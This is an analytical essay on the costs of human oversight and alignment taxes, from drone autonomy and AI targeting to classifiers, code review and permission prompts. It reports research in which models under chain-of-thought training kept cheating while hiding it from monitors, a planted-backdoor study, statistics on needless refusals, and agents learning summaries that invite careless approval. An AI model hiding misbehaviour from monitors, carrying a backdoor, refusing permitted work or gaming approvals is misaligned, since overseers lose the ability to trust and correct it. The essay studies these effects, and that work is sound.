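Drones under jamming fall between these cases. Both armies in Ukraine use first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The signal can arrive two to three seconds late, and in that time a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres. Jammers around valuable targets can also cut the link. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone for the last stretch.

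The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The reported success rate is 10–20% with manual control and 70–80% with autonomous navigation. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the ranges are consistent with anything from 3.5 to eight times. A target that once took eight or nine drones may now take one or two.

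These figures don't come from a trial with matched pilots, targets and jamming, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official predicted a hit rate of about 80% for AI-operated drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so the later figure may partly repeat an expectation. The size of the penalty also depends on the manual baseline. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% by hand. If manual crews hit 15% of the time and assisted crews 75%, the manual side needs 2.2 times as many crews for a draw under the square law. If manual crews hit 40% of the time, it needs 1.4 times as many.

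Even a twofold gain would be large, but the figures measure how much AI helps to steer towards a truck that a person has already chosen, so they don't show the penalty for human oversight. If a mission takes 20 minutes and the pilot spends ten seconds confirming the target, approval reduces the crew's effectiveness by about 0.8%.

A veto that must work until impact would carry a much larger penalty. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks on from a kilometre away takes 36 seconds to arrive, and it may spend the last 11 seconds inside a 300-metre zone where jamming cuts the pilot's link. An army that required a working link until impact would have to abort many of the strikes that terminal guidance makes possible.

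Requiring a person to approve each strike could also become a serious disadvantage if drones attacked in large groups. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 17 minutes to approve 100 targets. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with such swarms, and no system that routinely located, selected and attacked targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War similarly describes limited AI adaptations as steps toward fully AI-powered drones.

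### Planning and targeting

The US Air Force has compared people and AI at planning in a series of experiments called DASH and a larger one called MASH. Participants had to produce courses of action, such as which aircraft should strike which targets and by what route. The results below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

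| Experiment | People using ordinary methods | With AI tools | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Baseline | Seven times as fast | About as many as people made |
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some AI plans wouldn't have worked |
| DASH 3 (2025) | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans viable, 97% from the best tool |
| MASH (May 2026) | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | Analysis still under way |

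The Air Force was testing tools it hoped to develop further. The MASH figures come from one captain's description of the team's work. In DASH 2, the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Major General Robert Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check the plans.

The 97% in DASH 3 also makes AI look better than it is, for reasons that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could read it. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. None of the six companies' tools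 was ready for operational use.

A military that keeps people in charge can use these tools too, so a test of oversight would compare checked AI plans with unchecked ones. Suppose the AI takes a minute to produce a plan, an officer takes five more to check it, and the aircraft need an hour to reach the target. The check lengthens the operation from 61 minutes to 66, which reduces the number of strikes per hour by about 8%. If the officer catches every bad plan and the AI replaces it at once, checking increases the number of successful strikes per hour whenever fewer than 92% of the AI's plans would work. If 97% would work, an unchecked force would carry out slightly more successful strikes per hour, not counting the harm from its bad plans.

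Evidence about staffing has the same limitation. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment that about 20 people in those exercises matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, presents the corps's work with technology companies as one of the military's success stories.

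This is a 99% reduction in staff, although an exercise is easier than a war. It measures the value of AI rather than the penalty for human oversight, because human analysts still validated the labels that the software put on possible targets. But a smaller staff could have much less time to validate each target. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. At that pace, a cell of 2,000 people working 12-hour shifts would have 24 hours of staff time per target, and a cell of 20 would have about 14 minutes.

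Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, mostly students. US officials said an investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The finding doesn't establish that AI chose the school, but the strike shows how much harm a single targeting error can do. A comparison of planning speeds leaves that harm out.

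### From battles to the survival of states

War alone selects among states very slowly. Suppose each state faces a 1% chance a year of a war for its survival, and keeping humans in control lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. Its extra risk of disappearing is 0.1% a year, or a growth gap of 0.001. States that keep humans in control would then take about 4,600 years to fall from half of all states to 1%. If such wars came five times as often and human control meant certain defeat, the fall would still take 184 years. Both times would be shorter if the winners grew by absorbing the losers.

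War also seldom destroys modern states. No member of the United Nations has permanently disappeared through conquest since the UN was founded in 1945. Kuwait's army could not stop Iraq from annexing the country in 1990, but a coalition restored its independence within seven months. Size and allies decided that war, and they can outweigh a modest difference in efficiency.

They are less reassuring for a state that is outnumbered and fighting largely with its own troops. Under the square law, a force facing an enemy twice its size needs units four times as effective to match it, so it can't easily accept a 10% penalty. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as an existential necessity for Ukraine, given Russia's larger forces. Weaker states may therefore face the strongest pressure to hand decisions to machines, and stronger states may follow for fear of falling behind.

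Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An unauthorised strike can also widen a war that a government wants to contain. One Ukrainian targeting system requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its targeting functions. However, these are reasons to keep commanders in control, and a ruler who fears mutiny might welcome weapons that can't disobey.

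Selection can also happen without a war, because governments bargain based on how they expect a war would go. In a standard model of crisis bargaining, each side can demand roughly what it expects to gain by fighting. If human control lowers a state's chance of victory from 50% to 45%, the state gives up about 5% of whatever is in dispute. Repeated concessions could weaken the state, and its allies might look for a stronger partner.

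Defence ministries likewise buy weapons on expected performance. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's total. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the equivalent Russian effort. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command partly operational by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where outnumbered English archers defeated a French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France later won the war.

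The new command's stated mission is to supply cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and an army can buy these and still require a person to approve every strike. A dispute over Maven bears more directly on restraint. Anthropic's model Claude provided Maven's language functions under terms that barred its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop those limits and permit any lawful use, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements to provide their technology on classified networks.

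Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The company's penalty came from a buyer's decision rather than a measured shortfall in combat, so buyers can punish restraint even when its effect on military performance is unknown.

### Current policy on human judgement

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would clarify some of this. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and record how they selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear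 weapon, but not from being used in nuclear targeting.

These rules mostly describe a supervisor with a veto, which is the role that creates the smallest disadvantage in a fast engagement. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the wider defence bill, while the Senate text had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

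International rules are further off. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. States did pledge to develop new rules within two years, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide after that whether to make it binding.

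## Measured alignment taxes

Researchers have measured the alignment tax mostly as a loss of capability, which Leike calls a performance tax. The results range from a gain in capability to a loss of about half a model's score on reasoning tests. Much of that range comes from differences in training methods and baselines.

### Early language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers people had written. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 learned to produce answers the second model scored highly.

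This training lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step. These are the scores of the largest model, out of 100:

| Test | GPT-3 | After alignment training | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), solved examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
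| The same, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), solved examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| The same, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The fix worked much better when the prompt contained solved examples. Without them, the DROP score stayed 45% below GPT-3's. Part of that gap may be stylistic, because the test compares an answer's wording with a short expected answer, and a model trained to be helpful may write a longer one. The fix also doubled the training time of the last step, so OpenAI reduced the performance tax but increased the development tax.

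Two studies from Anthropic found smaller alignment taxes in larger models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very light method, a prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a test of predicting words in a text, it imposed a small tax at every size. They warned that stronger interventions might still impose a large tax.

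In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tried a stronger method, training models on human preferences much as OpenAI had. They averaged scores on seven language tests. Small models scored lower after the training, which they called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

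### Reasoning models

The tax reappeared in models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two datasets. The responses in SafeChain included long reasoning, while those in DirectRefusal had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

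| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by only seven points and halved the rate of harmful answers. Results also varied between models. On the science test, SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model by only one point and that of another model, LIMO, by eight. LIMO's rate of harmful answers also rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

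Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Their safety stage contained no reasoning problems, so nothing in it maintained the model's earlier skills. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, nearly removed the loss by training on both kinds of problem at once. Each training step computes one direction of change that would improve safety, *s*, and one that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of *s* that points against *r*:

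corrected *s* = *s* − (*s* · *r* ÷ |*r*|²) × *r*

Here *s* · *r* measures how far the two directions agree, and is negative when they conflict. If the step is small enough, the corrected safety update no longer reduces performance on the reasoning problems used in training.

The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a model with 14 billion parameters and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion. The smaller model's average score on safety tests rose from 44 to 93. But its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a much larger drop than the one in its five-test average.

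The smaller model also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal rate on three sets of requests chosen to test for needless refusals rose from 5% to 48%, then fell to 22% after extra training on harmless examples. The reported safety scores indicate that the reasoning results came from the version that refused 48% of these requests, so the well-preserved reasoning and the lower refusal rate may belong to different versions.

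### Filters against misuse

Developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. Leike measures the tax in extra computing power per answer, so the computing power that classifiers use counts directly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version of the company's classifiers, from 2025, with the version it described in January 2026.

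| | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Resistance to attack | Success rate of attacks cut from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

The newest version reuses calculations that the main model has already made. It screens every conversation with a test of the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a 40-fold reduction in computing power compared with an intermediate design. Compared with the first version, the reduction is about 24-fold.

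A reduction of this size could decide whether a company stays in business. If computing makes up half of a seller's costs, the first version would raise its total costs by about 12% and the newest by 0.5%. In Tsoy's model, if ten firms sell nearly identical products and unit costs are half the highest price anyone would pay, the 12% increase would leave the seller with no customers. The 0.5% increase would reduce its sales by about 5%.

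The competitive penalty from refusals is harder to estimate because they mostly affect a few kinds of customer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test but 26% of those in a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

A measurement from August 2026 shows how much current models differ. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards:

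| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused to work on nearly as many toxins as Sonnet, with about a sixth as many needless refusals, so a model can avoid most of Sonnet's needless refusals and still be nearly as cautious. A model that refuses over a third of harmless work could be useless to a biology laboratory, even if other customers never notice its safeguards.

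### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which a developer can check for signs of cheating or deception. Keeping it informative can require accepting a "monitorability tax", a term OpenAI has used for two different tradeoffs.

One alignment tax is extra computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models are usually easier to monitor when they think for longer. A developer can therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and performs about as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall.

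The other tax is the capability that a developer gives up by avoiding some kinds of training. *CoT Monitoring* describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which penalising suspicious reasoning at first made models more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The capability lost this way is hard to measure, because a developer would have to train the less readable model to find out how much better it was.

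Readability can also decline under this policy. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for OpenAI's 2026 model Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If monitoring has become less informative, a low monitorability tax may only mean that the developer is getting less useful monitoring in return.

### Development costs and delay

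Alignment training has used little computing power compared with the original training. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final runs took 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole development cost is higher partly because it includes staff and the people who rated answers. Huang and colleagues' safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, but it badly damaged the model's performance. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors to apply their method to a model with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

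Testing takes labour as well as computing power. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers, or about 42 working weeks for one person. Several testers can share that work, so the figure doesn't measure how long testing delayed a release.

Leike's estimate that aligning a model takes three months gives a better idea of how much delay could matter. Suppose a company's output doubles every year but stops growing for three months while it aligns a new model. If this happens once, a company that started with half the market falls to 45.7%. If it happens every year, the growth gap is 0.17 and the company's share falls to 1% in about 27 years. These figures assume that a rival could skip all three months and sell its model straight from pretraining.

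### The case for a negative tax

A rival that did so would have trouble finding customers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The benchmark losses mattered less to customers than they might seem to, because only about 18% of requests to OpenAI's models involved answering questions or classifying text, while about 57% involved brainstorming or open-ended writing.

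The small InstructGPT model that people preferred to GPT-3 had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If computing power per answer is proportional to model size, the aligned model did better with less than 1% of the computing power, which is a tax of about −99% in Leike's unit. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

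This argument is convincing for the part of alignment that customers want, which is a model that understands a request and tries to fulfil it. It is weaker for safeguards that protect other people. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when it trained InstructGPT, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be biased, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A model trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa.

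### What the figures leave out

A careless company would probably train its model to be helpful and leave out the safeguards, rather than sell a raw pretrained model, so a helpful-only model is the right baseline for a selection argument. Bai and colleagues trained such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Comparing a safeguarded model with a raw one credits the safeguards with a gain that came from helpfulness training. The classifier figures avoid this problem because they come from the same assistant with and without the filter.

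An alignment tax also means little without knowing how much safety was gained. With one of Huang and colleagues' two datasets, accuracy fell by seven points and harmful answers were halved, while with the other, accuracy fell by 31 points and harmful answers were nearly eliminated. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed the research and found no paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with a model's capability.

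Canale's experiments also show why the target may be misleading. In one, Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, in five models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Safety training that didn't use the trigger failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five. An evaluation without the trigger could have made it look as if a small amount of training had worked on all five.

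The same difficulty arises when people can't judge a model's work. Contractors working for Askell and colleagues rated models higher as the models grew from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but saw little difference between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar ratings to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly. Methods that rely on human ratings, including InstructGPT's, work only if people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

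Leike expects that people will need AI help to evaluate models whose work is too hard for them to judge alone. Researchers might find an alignment method that works at every level of capability, so that they only have to develop it once. Or each generation of AI might need new alignment work, in which case performance taxes could compound from one generation to the next. Existing measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities because they cover methods whose results people can still check. To measure the tax on a system beyond human evaluation, researchers would first need another way to tell whether its alignment had succeeded.

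## The measured cost of human checking

A company that keeps people in charge of its AI has to pay them, however well aligned the AI is. A commenter in an online debate about gradual disempowerment compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A spends $5,000 on one employee and the rest on five AI workers, while company B spends it all on ten AI workers. If the person adds nothing to output, B does twice as much work for the same money. The commenter expected investors to back B and A to go bankrupt.

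Company A's costs are double because its one employee covers only five AI workers. If an overseer costs as much as *w* AI workers and covers *n* of them, then

unit cost with oversight = (1 + *w* ÷ *n*) × unit cost without it

With *w* at 5, the span of oversight makes the difference between ruin and a minor expense:

| AI workers per overseer | Increase in unit cost | Sales lost to unsupervised rivals |
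|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | All |
| 50 | 10% | 91% |
| 500 | 1% | 9% |

The last column repeats the earlier calculation from Tsoy's model for ten firms that sell nearly identical products. It also assumes that AI workers and their overseers are a firm's only costs. Counting rent, materials or other staff would make the percentage increase smaller.

The span depends on how much checking each AI worker gets. Suppose an AI worker takes 96 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check one. In an eight-hour day, an overseer can cover five AI workers by checking every action, 50 by checking a tenth of them, and 500 by checking a hundredth. A company can therefore widen the span by using AI that needs fewer checks or by doing fewer checks than its AI needs, and its payroll falls by the same amount either way.

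### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis have some of the clearest published staffing ratios. When a car is stuck or can't determine how to proceed, a remote worker advises it. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. The Chinese operator WeRide went from one for every ten vehicles in 2024 to one for every 40, according to MarketBeat's account of an earnings call, and an executive called the remaining labour cost "marginal". Pony.ai, a competitor, expected to reach one for every 30 by the end of 2025, according to a company release that iTiger reposted. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles.

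A driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, according to Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. If the share is half and a remote worker earns the same as a driver, the cost of remote assistance is easy to compare with the cost of the taxi:

| Vehicles per remote worker | Cost of assistance as a share of a conventional taxi's cost |
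|---|---|
| 3 (former Chinese rule) | 17% |
| 10 (WeRide, 2024) | 5% |
| 30 (Pony.ai's target) | 1.7% |
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | 1.2% |

Each Waymo agent covers fewer than 43 active cars, because some cars are parked or charging at any moment. The number of rides gives a firmer estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes less than two minutes of agent time, including time spent waiting for requests. At $30 an hour, that time would cost about 88 cents per ride.

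These costs are low, but most of them aren't for oversight. Waymo's agents respond only when a car requests information, rather than monitoring the cars, and the car can reject their advice. If a car makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request. A rival that dismissed its remote workers would also gain little, because its cars would sometimes get stuck in the road.

The advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that a federal investigation found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in staffing ratios comes from cars that need less help.

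Remote workers are also only part of the staff. Robotaxis need people to clean and repair them, rescue them from the roadside and deal with passengers, and a company would need most of these workers even if nobody supervised the driving. Salvador cites a model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston in which replacing conventional taxis with robotaxis removes 57–76% of frontline jobs. Labour remains a significant expense in the model, but annual mileage and the share of time a car is in use matter more to whether a robotaxi can compete.

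### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act estimated that an organisation using a "high-risk" system, such as one that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates, would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on the time people spent overseeing it. The Commission assumed that an average system would cost about €170,000, so oversight would cost 3–5% of the purchase price each year.

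This forecast was made before companies had to comply, and it covers systems that mostly advise on one decision at a time. At €40 an hour, the forecast amount pays for only 30 to 48 minutes of work per working day. A bank that scored 200 loan applicants a day would have between 9 and 14 seconds for each. The daily total may be enough to examine a few unusual cases properly, but not all 200. A bank that gave every applicant five minutes would spend about €167,000 a year, nearly the price of the system.

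### Reviewing code written by AI

Software projects keep public records of who reviews each change. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, and others can review the change before merging it into the program. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. If review makes up a fifth of the cost of a change and each round costs the same, the extra rounds add about 2.4% to the total cost.

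The number of changes matters much more. If AI doubles it, a team that reviews everything has 124% more reviewing to do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a growing gap between the volume of code and people's capacity to review it, which has led projects to use AI agents as reviewers too. Open-source projects have also become more defensive. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their new policies generally permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and take responsibility for the result.

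Review times vary widely between changes, which an average doesn't show. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written requests merged instantly. Many others needed revisions, and agents often abandoned them after a reviewer gave subjective feedback, which wasted the reviewer's time.

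The same paper describes a model that predicts, before anyone looks at a request, whether it will take a lot of work. The fifth of requests that the model selected included 69% of the laborious ones. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but the model sorts requests by effort rather than danger, so it could pass over a dangerous change that takes seconds to read, such as one line that disables a password check.

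Many of the savings so far come from skipping review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. A person took part in the recorded review of only 5,350 requests, or 16% of the total. Some project maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment, so the true share is probably higher. If a proper review takes an hour and 16% of requests get one, the average is under ten minutes per request. A company that used this average to plan for reviewing every request would need six times as much time as it had planned.

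### When a person makes the result worse

Besides taking time, a reviewer can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *d* be the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

*d* ÷ *f* > AI's accuracy ÷ (1 − AI's accuracy)

If the AI is right 60% of the time, the reviewer has to be 1.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and to 99 at 99% accuracy.

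*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where people were better alone.

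In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but the two together scored 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The people who knew about birds also seem to have known when to ignore the AI. Combining people and AI generally reduced accuracy on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis. Combinations did better at creating things such as text, but few experiments tested this, and the average gain could have been due to chance.

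Most of these experiments used AI far weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date. The formula suggests that better AI would make it harder for a reviewer to help, unless the reviewer also got better at telling which answers were wrong.

Later medical trials are consistent with that. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases about treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only conventional resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. But the doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction, so a doctor's review might still have improved the answers or made them worse.

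*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. In the study, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI received a language model's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. A hospital that relied on such doctors to check the AI would have paid for their time and still acted on many of the errors.

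Breast cancer screening shows that people and AI can divide work effectively. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, an AI system sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and low-risk scans to only one. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then reported that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under the usual method. Because a person still read every scan and no group used AI alone, the trial measured the saving from using AI but not what the remaining radiologists contributed.

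Accuracy is also a poor measure of human review when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 2% of its right answers. Review lowers accuracy to 97.5%, but if a missed error does 100 times as much damage as a spoiled answer, it also cuts the expected damage almost in half. Selection arguments are about rare, very harmful errors, which barely affect average scores in an experiment.

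### Approval without checking

All this assumes that the reviewer actually reviews. In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

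An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People stopped only six of the commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The human check would also have delayed every command.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests in its own product with the classifier. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with these results. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

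A check that costs little can be an expensive way to catch an error:

time per error caught = time per check ÷ (share of actions that are dangerous × share of those caught)

If each check takes ten seconds and one command in a thousand is dangerous, people spend 2.8 hours checking for every dangerous command that comes up. For each dangerous command they stop, they spend about 20 hours if they detect 13.6% of them and about 56 hours if they detect 5%, even though the time per command is ten seconds in both cases.

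Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why human approval easily becomes a formality. A person using an agent has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than the person can read them. After approving one request after another, the person develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval more likely.

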